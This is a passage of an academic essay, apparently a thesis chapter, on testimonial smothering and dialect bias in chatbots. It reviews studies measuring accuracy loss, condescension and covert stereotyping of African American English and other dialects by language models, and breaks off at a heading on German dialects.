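A prompt is often just a question, and a person who only asks a question has no testimony to smother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes testimony as primarily saying, telling or asserting something, and to assert something is to put it forward as true. "What's the capital of Peru?" asserts nothing. The tenant's "Do I?" also asserts nothing, but the sentences before it make assertions. Anyone who wants advice about a lease, a rash or a marriage has to supply facts, so smothering is possible in such conversations, though hardly possible when someone only asks trivia questions.

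The philosopher Jennifer Lackey defines testifying as reasonably intending an act of communication to convey information, at least partly through its content, and Mohamed adopts this definition in her thesis. It does not mention the listener's mind, although one could object that testimony needs a listener who can come to know what it is told. The tenant intends the fact about her landlord to reach whatever is producing the advice, which is reasonable because chatbots do use the facts in a prompt.

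Dotson sets a stricter standard, which requires the listener to grasp what the speaker is doing with her words. If no program can ever do this, then every attempt to tell a chatbot something fails in any dialect, and the tenant has no special complaint. It seems better to use a weaker standard, which is whether the answer takes account of the fact as a good adviser's would. A model could do this for standard English but not for AAE, and the tenant would then have a complaint that her neighbour does not.

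People can also hold back questions. Suppose the tenant wonders whether she could withhold her rent, but doesn't ask because she expects a muddled reply. She misses an answer she may have badly needed, but she hasn't withheld testimony, so Dotson's term does not strictly apply.

### What she risks

The tenant's testimony can be unsafe and risky in Dotson's sense. Suppose the chatbot takes "been knowing" to mean that the landlord now knows about the leak. It tells the tenant to give him a reasonable time to deal with it, and adds that tenants usually have to pay for damage they were slow to report. She then pays for floor damage she doesn't owe money for. Unlike the false belief in Dotson's domestic violence case, this misreading is returned to the speaker as advice, which harms her if she follows it.

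The chatbot can also pass the misreading on to other people. A housing association's chatbot might send staff the summary "tenant reports leak", and the person who decides about the floor would never see the tenant's own words.

Bad advice is the clearest risk, but the chatbot might also correct her grammar or explain what a lease is. Harvin's conversation in the library suggests that the harm need not be large, so condescension may be enough for smothering to occur. Some people, though, will mind condescension much less from a program than from a stranger.

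A tenant may also worry that the system will guess her race or income from her dialect and answer accordingly. It could do this even if it understood every word. If she changes how she writes to avoid being profiled, she may be smothering her culture in Falbo and LaCroix's sense, but she isn't responding to the kind of incompetence that Dotson describes.

### Whether a program can be incompetent

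A researcher can test a chatbot for both parts of Dotson's competence, understanding a message and noticing a failure to understand it, without settling whether the chatbot has a mind. Given the tenant's full message, the chatbot would show competence if it based its advice on the landlord having known about the leak for a long time, or if it asked how long he had known. Asking is probably better, since the written "been" is ambiguous. The chatbot would show incompetence if it answered confidently as though he had only just found out.

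A chatbot's knowledge of a dialect also has to be kept up to date, because dialects change. Kortenhoven found that in 2010, Twitter users wrote "I'm knowing" about 5.5 times for every 100 times they wrote "I be knowing". By 2015, the rate had risen to 108 per 100. Older descriptions of AAE treat "knowing" without a marker such as "been" or "be" as ungrammatical, so a developer who relied on them would test a chatbot against outdated grammar.

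Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, gives a reason to expect that models won't detect their own misunderstandings. She takes the term epistemic friction from the philosopher José Medina, who uses it for the productive tension between people who see things differently. This friction makes people aware of gaps in their own understanding. Ramsoomair argues that language models remove it, so people have fewer occasions to clarify what they meant. She adds that a model cannot detect gaps in shared concepts because it has no lived experience to compare with its training text.

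The claim about lived experience seems too strong when applied to grammar. A program can ask "How long has he known?" without having rented a flat, and it is easy to check whether it does. But the point about smoothness applies directly to the tenant, because a polite, well-organised answer to the wrong question gives her very little to object to.

This makes chatbots an odd fit for Dotson's account, in which the speaker goes quiet because her audience has shown its incompetence. A chatbot that told the tenant to let her landlord know about the leak would show its incompetence as plainly as the woman in the library did. But if it only said that tenants are often liable for water damage, she might never realise that it had missed her point. The advice would be bad, but she would write her next message as freely as her first, so no smothering would occur.

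The tenant may also have formed her expectations elsewhere, such as from a voice assistant or an automated phone line. On Warman's looser version of the account, she only needs good reason to expect not to be understood. But software changes quickly, so such reasons soon go out of date. A newer model might have understood her. She would still be holding something back because earlier systems misunderstood her, but testing the new model would reveal nothing wrong with it.

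### Whose ignorance it is

Falbo and LaCroix write that technology can encode pernicious ignorance, but they leave open who is ignorant. A program that misreads "been knowing" is in some ways like a dictionary that lacks a word, and we don't usually call a dictionary ignorant. The developers are better candidates, since they may know nothing about AAE, or may know about it but not have tested for it. The organisation that bought the chatbot may not have asked whether they did.

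In *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, Dotson expects the party that hears the speaker to be the one that is ignorant. A chatbot receives the message but may be incapable of ignorance, and the people who are capable of it take no part in the conversation. The simplest fix is to say that the model misreads the message and the companies are responsible. This stretches Dotson's wording but keeps her tests of predictability and harm, and a chatbot's misreading can meet both. Linguists have described stressed "been" in print for decades. A company that offers advice to the American public without ever checking whether its model can interpret the form should expect some tenants to get the wrong answer.

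Kay and colleagues make a harsher charge, using the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus's idea of wilful hermeneutical ignorance, in which people go on misinterpreting others' experiences even after hearing them explained. Kay and colleagues write that AI developers' power may make them less likely to notice or correct such failures, even when somebody shows them the evidence. That may well be true of some companies, but the smiling warriors only illustrate a model's failure. The charge needs evidence that a developer heard about the problem and did nothing.

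Kay and colleagues also attribute this ignorance to inherent limits of current technology, since models lack people's bodily and cultural experience. Perhaps no model can learn from text what it is like to smile for a conqueror. But the meaning of "been knowing" can be explained in one line of a linguistics paper, so if a model gets it wrong, a lack of bodily experience is probably not the reason.

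### Other reasons for what people type

People often shorten messages to machines because years of using search engines have taught them to type a few keywords. A standard English speaker with the same leak might well write "tenant liable floor damage leak?" and leave out just as much, so a short message is not by itself evidence of smothering. But even the writer can find it hard to separate efficiency from smothering. If the tenant has learned that she needs three attempts to get across that the landlord has long known about the leak, leaving it out saves time. Her neighbour, who needs one attempt, has less reason to drop it. The tenant could truthfully say that she was keeping things short, even though including the fact took so much effort because of the chatbot's incompetence.

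Restyling a message doesn't have to remove anything, as the tenant's example shows, but it can leave out facts by accident. If she had written "has known about the leak" without "for a long time", she would have omitted the crucial part without deciding to hold it back. Whether restyling counts as cultural smothering depends on what it means to her. Falbo and LaCroix's conclusion, as they state it, seems to cover anyone who has to conform to use a system, which is too broad because many people restyle without any sense of loss.

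A more interesting objection is that people may tell a machine more than they would tell a person. A chatbot does not raise an eyebrow or gossip, so the tenant might tell it that she is two months behind on her rent, which she would never admit to the landlord's office. This is plausible and is a serious objection to Warman's extension of smothering to patients who expect contempt, since they might hold back less with a chatbot. It is a much weaker objection to Dotson's original idea, because a speaker who is safe from contempt may still be misunderstood. The same tenant could, in one message, admit to the unpaid rent but leave out how long the landlord has known about the leak, because the chatbot got that wrong yesterday.

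### What would count as a case

A researcher would have to know that the tenant had more to tell before calling her trimmed message testimonial smothering, and the transcript can't show this. The researcher could have her explain the problem aloud to someone who speaks her dialect, then watch her write to the chatbot and compare the two. The comparison would show whether she left out the fact that the landlord had long known about the problem, or included it in different grammar.

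Her omission counts as smothering only if she left the fact out because she expected the chatbot to get it wrong, not because she was in a hurry, thought it irrelevant or wanted to keep it private. Asking her afterwards would help, but people are not always good at explaining why they left something out. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could show one group of AAE speakers a reply that plainly misreads their dialect and another group a reply that gets it right, then see which group leaves more out of the next message. They would also need a group of standard English speakers who had received an equally annoying misreading. If that group left out just as much, the experiment would show that people say less after a chatbot misreads them, whatever their dialect.

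The expectation also needs a source, either a misreading in the same conversation or past experience with similar systems, and the misreading has to follow from dialect. A researcher can easily check whether it does by sending the full and restyled messages to the same model several times each. If the advice about the floor is wrong for the full message and right for the restyled one, the chatbot fails where the tenant expected it to. If both get the right advice, she may still be smothering her testimony because of her experience with earlier systems, and the remedy would have to include persuading her that this one is different.

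Cultural smothering would require different evidence. The tenant's prompt would include all the facts but not her dialect. She would need to have changed her dialect under pressure and to regard the change as hiding something. Only she can report this, so counting standard English prompts from speakers of African American English could not establish that cultural smothering had occurred.

Withdrawal is the hardest to observe, because researchers would have to find people with leaking sinks before they had decided whom to ask.

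## How dialect grammar affects the accuracy of answers

Researchers can test whether a model answers dialect speakers less accurately by giving it the same question in standard English and in a dialect, then marking both answers. Most use questions with an answer key, such as exam questions, so that nobody has to judge which reply is better. The two versions must have the same meaning and register.

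### Rewriting questions by rule

Researchers need thousands of pairs to detect a difference of a few percentage points, and paying dialect speakers to write them is expensive, so many use a program instead. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) describes a program of the same name that rewrites standard English with the grammar of any of 50 English dialects. It has rules for 189 grammatical features from a catalogue that linguists compiled.

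The program first analyses the grammar of a sentence, such as which word is the subject and which is the verb, and then looks for places where a rule could apply. In "She is always studying", the rule for the zero copula deletes "is". Adding the rule for habitual "be" gives "She always be studying". The program uses a feature every time if the dialect requires it, 60% of the time if it is fairly common and 30% of the time if it is rare.

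Ziems and colleagues had 72 native speakers of ten dialects check about 19,000 pairs of sentences. The checkers made enough judgements to score 92 of the rules, and each of those was right more than 81% of the time. But only one checker spoke African American English (AAE). Errors also add up when several rules change the same sentence. The checkers accepted 82.7% of the altered questions in Chicano English, a variety spoken by many Mexican Americans, but only 66.1% in Indian English, where the program makes far more changes. Faulty sentences make a dialect look harder for a model than it is. BERT, an older language model, lost 6.4 points on the program's Indian English questions but 4.9 after speakers corrected them.

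Multi-VALUE changes grammar but not vocabulary, so it would never produce a dialect word such as "mardy". It also relies on how linguists transcribe speech, which may differ from how speakers type.

Because the program starts from standard English, its questions also never depend on a distinction specific to the dialect's grammar. The tenant's "been knowing" makes such a distinction, but removing "is" from a chemistry question does not. These tests can show whether unfamiliar grammar makes a model less accurate, but they do little to show whether the model understands such distinctions.

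### Answers lost and answers gained

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used Multi-VALUE to convert three sets of questions into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern English. The sets were BoolQ, with 9,427 yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google; SciQ, with 11,679 science exam questions; and MMLU, with 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They left the answers and any accompanying text in standard English. They tested Gemma-2B and Mistral 7B, two small models that anyone can download, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024.

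GPT-4o-mini answered 71.5% of the MMLU questions correctly in standard English and 69.2% in AAE, a drop of 2.3 points. Of the questions it got right in standard English, it got 7.7% wrong in AAE, which is about 5.5 in every 100 questions overall. Since the score fell by only 2.3 points, about 3.2 in every 100 must have changed from wrong to right.

The 7.7% figure is conditional, meaning it covers only questions the model had already answered correctly. A conditional comparison therefore counts every answer that goes from right to wrong and none that go from wrong to right. Leaving out those gains has the largest effect for a model that often guesses. Gemma-2B scored 34.1% on MMLU, where guessing would get about 25%, and 34.1% again when the questions were in Singaporean English. It had lost 21.6% of its correct answers and gained about as many new ones. The "20% reduction in accuracy" in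 Pan and colleagues' abstract comes from conditional comparisons.

Pan and colleagues emphasise the conditional figures because they cover questions the model can answer in standard English. This is reasonable, since some of the answers that change from wrong to right are probably lucky guesses. But some of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses too, and the model will get many of those wrong when it guesses again.

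Rewording a set of questions changes some of a model's answers even when the new wording is also standard English. To isolate the effect of dialect, researchers would need to paraphrase each question in standard English, changing it about as much as the dialect version does, and count how many correct answers are lost. If the paraphrases lost 6% of the correct answers, dialect would explain little of the 7.7% loss, but if they lost 1%, it would explain most of it. Pan and colleagues did not run this control. It would also help explain the overall drop in accuracy, because MMLU has been public since 2020, and a model trained on a question may do worse on any new wording of it.

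The overall drop of 2.3 points was also calculated from scores on different sets of questions. The dialect scores cover only the questions that Multi-VALUE altered, while the standard English score covers nearly all of them. This makes little difference for AAE, but it badly distorts the Chicano English result. GPT-4o-mini appears to lose 6.1 points on MMLU in Chicano English, more than in any other dialect, although Chicano English gets the fewest changes. The program altered only 6,772 questions, and these happened to be hard. The model got 4,506 of them (66.5%) right in standard English and 65.4% right in Chicano English, so the real drop was 1.1 points.

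The same correction for AAE leaves 11,182 questions, which divide roughly like this:

| | Right in AAE | Wrong in AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Right in standard English | 7,340 | 610 |
| Wrong in standard English | 400 | 2,830 |

If the rewriting made no difference, about as many answers should change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Instead, 610 became wrong and 400 became right, a gap far too large to be chance. The rewriting therefore lowered accuracy, but by about two questions in a hundred.

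Pan and colleagues also report scores that include the unaltered questions, which puts every dialect on the same set. GPT-4o-mini then lost the following numbers of percentage points:

| Dialect | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Appalachian English | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Southern English | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| African American English | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
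| Indian English | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Singaporean English | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The smaller models did worse on BoolQ, where Gemma-2B lost 3.5 points in AAE and Mistral 7B lost 2.8. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) finds similarly small overall drops in Arabic, from a prestigious dialect to a less prestigious one, for almost all the models it covers.

### Three rules and perplexity

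Pan and colleagues also applied the grammar rules one at a time. Dropping "the" rarely lowered accuracy. Existential "it", as in "it's a difference" for "there's a difference", lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on the questions where the rule could apply. Changing "you" to "y'all" lowered it by 1.3 points, and leaving out "be" before a noun phrase lowered it by 1.0.

Some individual failures are odd. GPT-4o-mini correctly said that there is no difference between a maid of honour and a chief bridesmaid, but answered yes when the question was phrased "is it a difference". It also gave the correct critical value for a 94% confidence interval, 1.88, when the question began "You need to construct". When the question began "Y'all gotta construct", it gave 1.96, the value for the much more common 95% interval, although "y'all" doesn't suggest a different interval. Perhaps the model was already close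 to answering 1.96, and the small difference in wording was enough to change its answer.

The "y'all" rule may also misrepresent Southern speech. The linguists' catalogue lists "y'all" as a plural form of "you", but Multi-VALUE also applied it to "can you drive with a beer in texas", where "you" means people in general, producing "can y'all drive with a beer in texas". GPT-4o-mini's answer changed from no to yes. If Southern speakers wouldn't use "y'all" there, this error isn't evidence of how the model treats them.

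According to Pan and colleagues, these three rules can explain most of the lost accuracy in several dialects. In the American dialects they examined, each rule alone accounted for 64% to 85% of the loss on questions where the rule applies and which the model had answered correctly in standard English. But existential "it" applies to only 1,629 questions, about one in twenty of the total, so training models on these three rules would not affect most questions.

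Conditional figures, which count only questions that the models answered correctly in standard English, may also exaggerate the importance of each rule. For Singaporean English, Pan and colleagues applied three common rules to such questions. Separately, the rules lowered accuracy by 2.8, 3.0 and 2.5 points, a total of 8.3, but together they lowered it by only 5.8. Many of the same unreliable answers probably become wrong whichever rule is applied. When Pan and colleagues included the questions that the models had first got wrong, so that gains counted too, the three rules together lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, more than the 1.2 predicted from their separate effects.

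Pan and colleagues connect the losses to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting each next word, or piece of a word, was on average as hard as choosing among ten equally likely options. Unfamiliar text has high perplexity. Measured with a separate model trained on web text, the SciQ questions averaged about 47 in standard English, 94 in Chicano English, 241 in AAE and 1,196 in Singaporean English. In general, the dialects with the highest perplexity also had the largest drops in accuracy.

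This fits the idea that models make more mistakes with grammar that was rare in their training data. The evidence is weak, though, because it covers only six dialects, all produced by the same program. The more rules the program applies to a question, the stranger the text becomes and the more chances there are of causing a wrong answer, so the two measures would probably rise together whatever the cause.

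### A shopping assistant that searched instead of answering

In a multiple-choice test, the model's task is clearly to answer a question. A chatbot on a website often has to work out what the user wants first, and dialect can make that harder.

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app, for quality-of-service harms, which occur when a system works less well for some people than for others. The researchers took questions that Amazon suggested or said customers had asked, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean. They used Multi-VALUE to rewrite the questions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They prepared each version in four forms: unchanged, in lower case, without punctuation and with typos. They entered all 720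 prompts, including the standard English ones, by hand.

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in standard English. The zero copula had the most striking effect. Rufus got 25 of 36 questions about a particular product wrong when the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?", compared with 6 of 108 when it was included, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?" Without the verb, Rufus searched for other jackets instead of consulting the product page.

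That is an increase from 6% to 69%, whereas leaving out "be" lowered accuracy on Pan and colleagues' exam questions by about one point. The likely reason is that "this jacket machine washable" looks like something a shopper would type into a search box. In standard English, "is" at the start marks the sentence as a question. Without "is", only the question mark does, and half of the prompts had no punctuation. Exam questions don't have this problem because they come with a list of possible answers.

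The sample is small, however, since each wording appeared in four forms and the 36 prompts therefore probably come from only nine sentences. They are better evidence of how Rufus handled this construction than of the share of AAE speakers' questions it would get wrong. Still, the pattern is hard to dismiss as noise, because Rufus consistently gave the same response when the researchers repeated a prompt. Amazon could also easily have tested for such a well-known feature of AAE.

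Typos widened the gap. Error rates were highest for prompts with both dialect grammar and typos. Among prompts with typos, those in Singaporean English had significantly higher error rates than those in standard English. One typo turned "OLED TVs" into "olde TVs", and Rufus explained that these are known for their vintage look. Dialect and typos won't necessarily compound in every system. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on typos combined with English in the style of second-language speakers. The combined effect differed from the sum of the separate effects in ways that depended on the task and the model.

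Harvey and colleagues write that prompts generated by a program can show bias against text in a dialect, but that a claim about bias against the people who speak it needs prompts written by people. Some of their Appalachian English prompts had so many changes that they no longer meant the same thing, and the researchers had to generate them again. Many of the Chicano English prompts came out identical to standard English.

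### Reasoning problems rewritten by AAE speakers

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning in AAE. Other AAE speakers checked that the rewritten problems sounded natural, and people who did not speak AAE checked that they kept all the essential information. The resulting test is called ReDial.

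Averaged over all the models, the share of problems solved fell from 59.7% in standard English to 52.9% in AAE. Every model did worse in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for all except the small Llama-3-8B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86.5% to 81.0%. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, fell from 83.2% to 71.6%. About 113 of the 141 problems it lost overall came from the planning problems, where the model has to work out how long a set of tasks takes when some can run at the same time. Its score on those fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its score on the AAE planning problems rose to 66.2% and the overall gap shrank to about four points.

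Grammar caused some of the errors. GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general remark and missed the instruction to give the function that name. Phrases such as "half as much as he be runnin'" led models to confuse quantities. Other differences between the original and AAE versions had little to do with grammar. For example, one AAE version replaced an instruction to encode the answer in a certain way with "wrap it up". ReDial therefore measures the effect of a whole way of writing, including word choice and probably some informality. This makes it more realistic than Multi-VALUE but less useful for isolating grammar.

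Lin and colleagues also used rules like Multi-VALUE's to rewrite the standard English problems. Accuracy generally fell further as they added more AAE features, but even the most heavily altered problems lowered it less than the human-written AAE versions did. Rule-based tests may therefore underestimate the loss of accuracy for AAE, although they overestimated it for Indian English in Ziems and colleagues' check.

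ReDial also allows a better test of whether perplexity explains the losses. Lin and colleagues added typos to the standard English problems until they were as hard for the models to predict as the AAE versions. The larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium, still did worse on AAE. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, got a similar result with nine small models and a corrected version of ReDial. Deleting 15% of the letters raised perplexity more than AAE did, yet AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points and no kind of scrambled spelling lowered it by more than 1.2. So perplexity alone does not explain the losses. A model can often correct a misspelling because the intended word is obvious, while an unfamiliar construction may lead it to a different but plausible reading.

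Yang also tested whether the accuracy gap comes from the way models break text into pieces. Models process common words whole and split rarer forms, so "building" may be one piece and "buildin'" three. On average, AAE text needs slightly more pieces per word. But when Yang made the models process text one character at a time, the gap widened in five of them and narrowed in four, so the cause seems to lie mainly in what the models learned in training.

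### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Yang's corrected ReDial includes results for two OpenAI models from 2026, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 mini. The table compares these with Lin and colleagues' results from late 2024, using only results where the model reasoned before answering. The points lost are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Test | Standard English | AAE | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
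| GPT-4o | Lin and colleagues | 82.6% | 78.4% | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lin and colleagues | 86.8% | 81.1% | 5.8 |
| o1-preview | Lin and colleagues | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yang | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | Yang | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 |

The dialect gap for OpenAI's models was about as large in 2026 as it had been in 2024 for o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. The comparison is rough because Yang turned the problems into multiple-choice questions, reworded the instructions, and removed duplicates and mistakes. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 lost 3.7 points, while GPT-4o had lost 11.6 when it answered directly. This difference may not reflect progress, because Yang told GPT-5.5 not to reason at all, whereas GPT-4o could still write out its steps. GPT-4o's losses also came mostly from the planning problems, whose format Yang changed.

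A three-point gap also matters more when a model makes few mistakes. GPT-5.5 got 8.9% of the problems wrong in standard English and 12.0% in AAE, so an AAE speaker would get about a third more wrong answers. For o1-preview, the increase was about a quarter. A small gap can be a sign of a weak model. In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026), Vistral-7B loses only 1.5 points on average between standard Vietnamese and regional dialects, but it scores about 50% on all of them. GPT-4o loses about 1 point and scores 77.8% in standard Vietnamese.

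*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-terra, the newest model with published results, on 400 questions about the contents of people's email. Multi-VALUE rewrote the questions in four dialects. As a control, which Pan and colleagues' study lacked, another model reworded them in plain standard English. GPT-5.6-terra scored 92.8% on the original questions, and four kinds of plain rewording changed that by between −0.5 and +0.3 points. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points with the Singaporean English questions, 2.7 with both the Nigerian and the Black South African English ones, and 3.9 with the Indian English ones. All four drops were statistically significant.

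This is the best evidence that dialect grammar lowers a recent model's accuracy more than rewording alone does. The losses persisted when the system had found the right email, so they came mostly from how the model interpreted the question or the email. But Chen and colleagues set Multi-VALUE to use dialect features as densely as it could, and few people would write an email query that way. The dialect versions also differed more from the original questions than the plain rewordings did, and larger changes within standard English could lower accuracy as much. Adding chatter to a question lowered it by 3.0 points, and hinting at a request instead of stating it lowered it by 3.2. Casual wording lowered it by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, so informality alone probably doesn't explain the dialect losses.

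Results were less consistent when the model had to use software tools to carry out tasks. In one set of 50 conversations, Indian English lowered the success rate by 14.7 points, while Black South African English did not lower it. Rewording the requests more concisely in standard English lowered the success rate by 9.0 points in the same set, so a drop of that size may not be due to dialect.

Chen and colleagues did not include AAE, and the newest model in Yang's AAE results is GPT-5.5. No published test of dialect and accuracy seems to cover the latest models, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, so whether they would give the tenant with the leak the right advice appears to be untested. Few tests use AAE as people actually speak it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) used 100 excerpts of real AAE speech,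 but it tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini could identify five grammatical features and continue the conversation.

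## How dialect and register affect tone, assumptions and advice

A chatbot might correctly tell the tenant with the leak that she doesn't owe her landlord anything for the floor, but also explain what a landlord is or assume, without being told, that she is behind on her rent. That reply would get full marks on a test with an answer key, though the tenant would probably rate it lower.

### Native speakers rate the replies

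Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, had native speakers of ten varieties of English judge replies to messages in their own variety. The ten were Standard American and Standard British English, plus eight others: African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. People had written the messages, which were about daily life, for other purposes, including as personal letters, tweets, text messages and Reddit posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo replied to them without being told to use any particular dialect. At least 11 speakers of each variety then scored replies from 1 to 5 on nine qualities.

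| Quality | Replies to the eight minority varieties, compared with replies to the two standard ones |
|---|---|
| Demeaning content | 25% worse |
| Stereotyping | 19% worse |
| Condescension | 15% worse |
| Comprehension | 9% worse |
| Naturalness | 8% worse |
| Respect | 10% better |

Each percentage compares two average scores. If replies to the standard varieties had averaged 2 out of 5 for demeaning content, "25% worse" would mean that replies to the minority varieties averaged 2.5, not that a quarter of them were demeaning.

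The averages also hide differences between the varieties. Speakers of all eight minority varieties gave worse scores for condescension than speakers of the standard ones, and the scores for Jamaican and Singaporean English were especially bad. But AAE speakers did not find the replies more stereotyping. Fleisig and colleagues had not expected this, and wonder whether OpenAI had worked on AAE in particular. The better score for respect also surprised them. They suggest that people may hear standard English itself as respectful, in which case a reply could seem both respectful and condescending.

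The study's main weakness is that each group rated different replies to different messages. The standard English messages came from Reddit forums about American and British cities, while the Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan and Nigerian ones came from personal letters. A chatbot's reply to a letter written to a friend may sound odd in any dialect. Nigerians and Americans may also use a five-point scale differently. A stricter test would have the same people rate replies to two versions of the same message, without knowing which version each reply answered.

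On the other hand, real speakers judged replies to real messages, which the tests that rewrite questions by rule can't offer. Their comments varied a lot. One Nigerian speaker felt "like I was being stereotyped a bit", while a Jamaican speaker was impressed that ChatGPT understood so much. (They had also seen replies in which the models imitated their dialect, so the comments aren't only about the default ones.)

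Users can see condescension or an obvious misunderstanding in a chatbot's reply, and may hold back because of it, but they can't see other effects of dialect there.

### Matched guise probing

Linguists developed the matched guise technique to study people. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers on traits such as intelligence and friendliness. In the strictest version, the same person makes both recordings, so the listeners can't be reacting to a different voice.

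Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the technique to language models and called the result matched guise probing. The journal *Nature* published the work later that year as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). The method has three steps:

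1. Take a tweet in AAE, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and a standard English version of it.
2. Put each into a sentence such as "A person who says '…' tends to be", and feed the two sentences to the model separately.
3. Compare the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after the African American English (AAE) tweet and 1% after the standard one, the model would associate laziness more with AAE. The prompt never mentions race. Hofmann and colleagues made this comparison with 2,019 pairs of tweets and several wordings of the prompt, on 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4.

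When GPT-4 was asked about Black people directly, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The adjectives it associated most with tweets in African American English (AAE) were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the associations with AAE most resembled the stereotypes of African Americans that researchers recorded among Americans in 1933. Training on people's ratings of answers seems to have improved what models say about Black people without clearly changing what they associate with the dialect. That may be why AAE speakers did not find GPT-3.5's replies stereotyping.

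The researchers also had the models make decisions about the people who wrote the tweets. In the imaginary trials, the tweet was the only evidence.

| Decision | All models, AAE | All models, standard English | GPT-4, AAE | GPT-4, standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% | 49.8% | 35.3% |
| Death, not life, for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
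| Low, not high, IQ | 67.0% | 60.3% | 94.5% | 83.0% |

The models also tended to match AAE with less prestigious jobs. They associated it most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. The link with prestige was modest, though, and for GPT-3.5 alone it was not statistically significant.

These tests are better evidence about systems that judge people, such as software that screens job applications, than about chatbots that give advice. Courts don't sentence people based on a single tweet, and a model's tendency to complete a sentence with "lazy" doesn't show what a chatbot would tell a tenant about her leak. Still, the tests give some support to the worry that a system might guess a user's background from her dialect and treat her accordingly. They also suggest that better comprehension would not remove the problem, because larger models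 predicted AAE text better than smaller ones but associated it more strongly with the old stereotypes.

### The trouble with the tweets

Harvey and colleagues, who audited Amazon's shopping assistant, argue that researchers shouldn't use the paired tweets for this purpose, because the two versions differ in more than dialect. Crowdworkers wrote the standard English versions and were told to correct the punctuation, remove emoticons and spell out abbreviations such as "lol". Many also removed contractions, which made the text even stiffer. They were told to keep all swear words except the n-word, but they often removed others too. Harvey and colleagues counted more swear words in the AAE tweet than in its pair in more than 10% of cases.

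The pairs of tweets used to compare dialects can also differ in swearing. This is a serious objection because language models tend to respond more negatively to text that contains swearing. A model that associates a tweet with rudeness may be reacting to an obscenity missing from the other version, so the pairs don't separate the effect of dialect from the effect of register.

As a better comparison, Harvey and colleagues suggest tweets that people had originally written in something closer to standard English. Hofmann and colleagues had in fact run their tests a second time on 2,000 unpaired tweets from the same collection that Harvey and colleagues recommend. Here is how many percentage points more often the models made the harsher decision for AAE:

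| Decision | Paired tweets | Unpaired tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Convict | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| Death sentence | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| Low IQ | 4.7 | 10.8 |

So the effect doesn't depend on the crowdworkers' rewriting. But unpaired tweets introduce another problem, because they can differ in topic and perhaps in how much people swear. The variation in the gaps also suggests that topic matters a good deal.

A third set of tests is more convincing because it changes one piece of grammar at a time. One prompt contains "she be drinking" and the other "she's usually drinking", with no swearing or emoticons in either. Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features of AAE this way, and on average each one strengthened the association with the 1933 stereotypes. Habitual "be" had the largest effect, and leaving the "-s" off "she sings" had the smallest. They also scrambled standard English tweets with random typos and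 word changes, which produced about half the effect of AAE, even though the scrambled text was much harder for the models to predict. An error that isn't part of AAE, "he am going", had no significant effect.

This is good evidence that the models reacted to AAE itself and not to nonstandard English in general. However, the researchers ran these tests only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which were already old in 2024, so the evidence for GPT-4 still comes from the tweets. Some of the features, such as "ain't", may also sound casual, not only African American.

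*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem because it uses the same tweet pairs. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. AAE tweets got worse ratings when the models saw them alone, and worse still when the models saw both versions together. That could matter a lot to an employer who uses a model to rank applicants. But seeing the tweets side by side makes it easier to notice when only one contains swearing, so some of the wider gap may have nothing to do with dialect.

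### Seven German dialects

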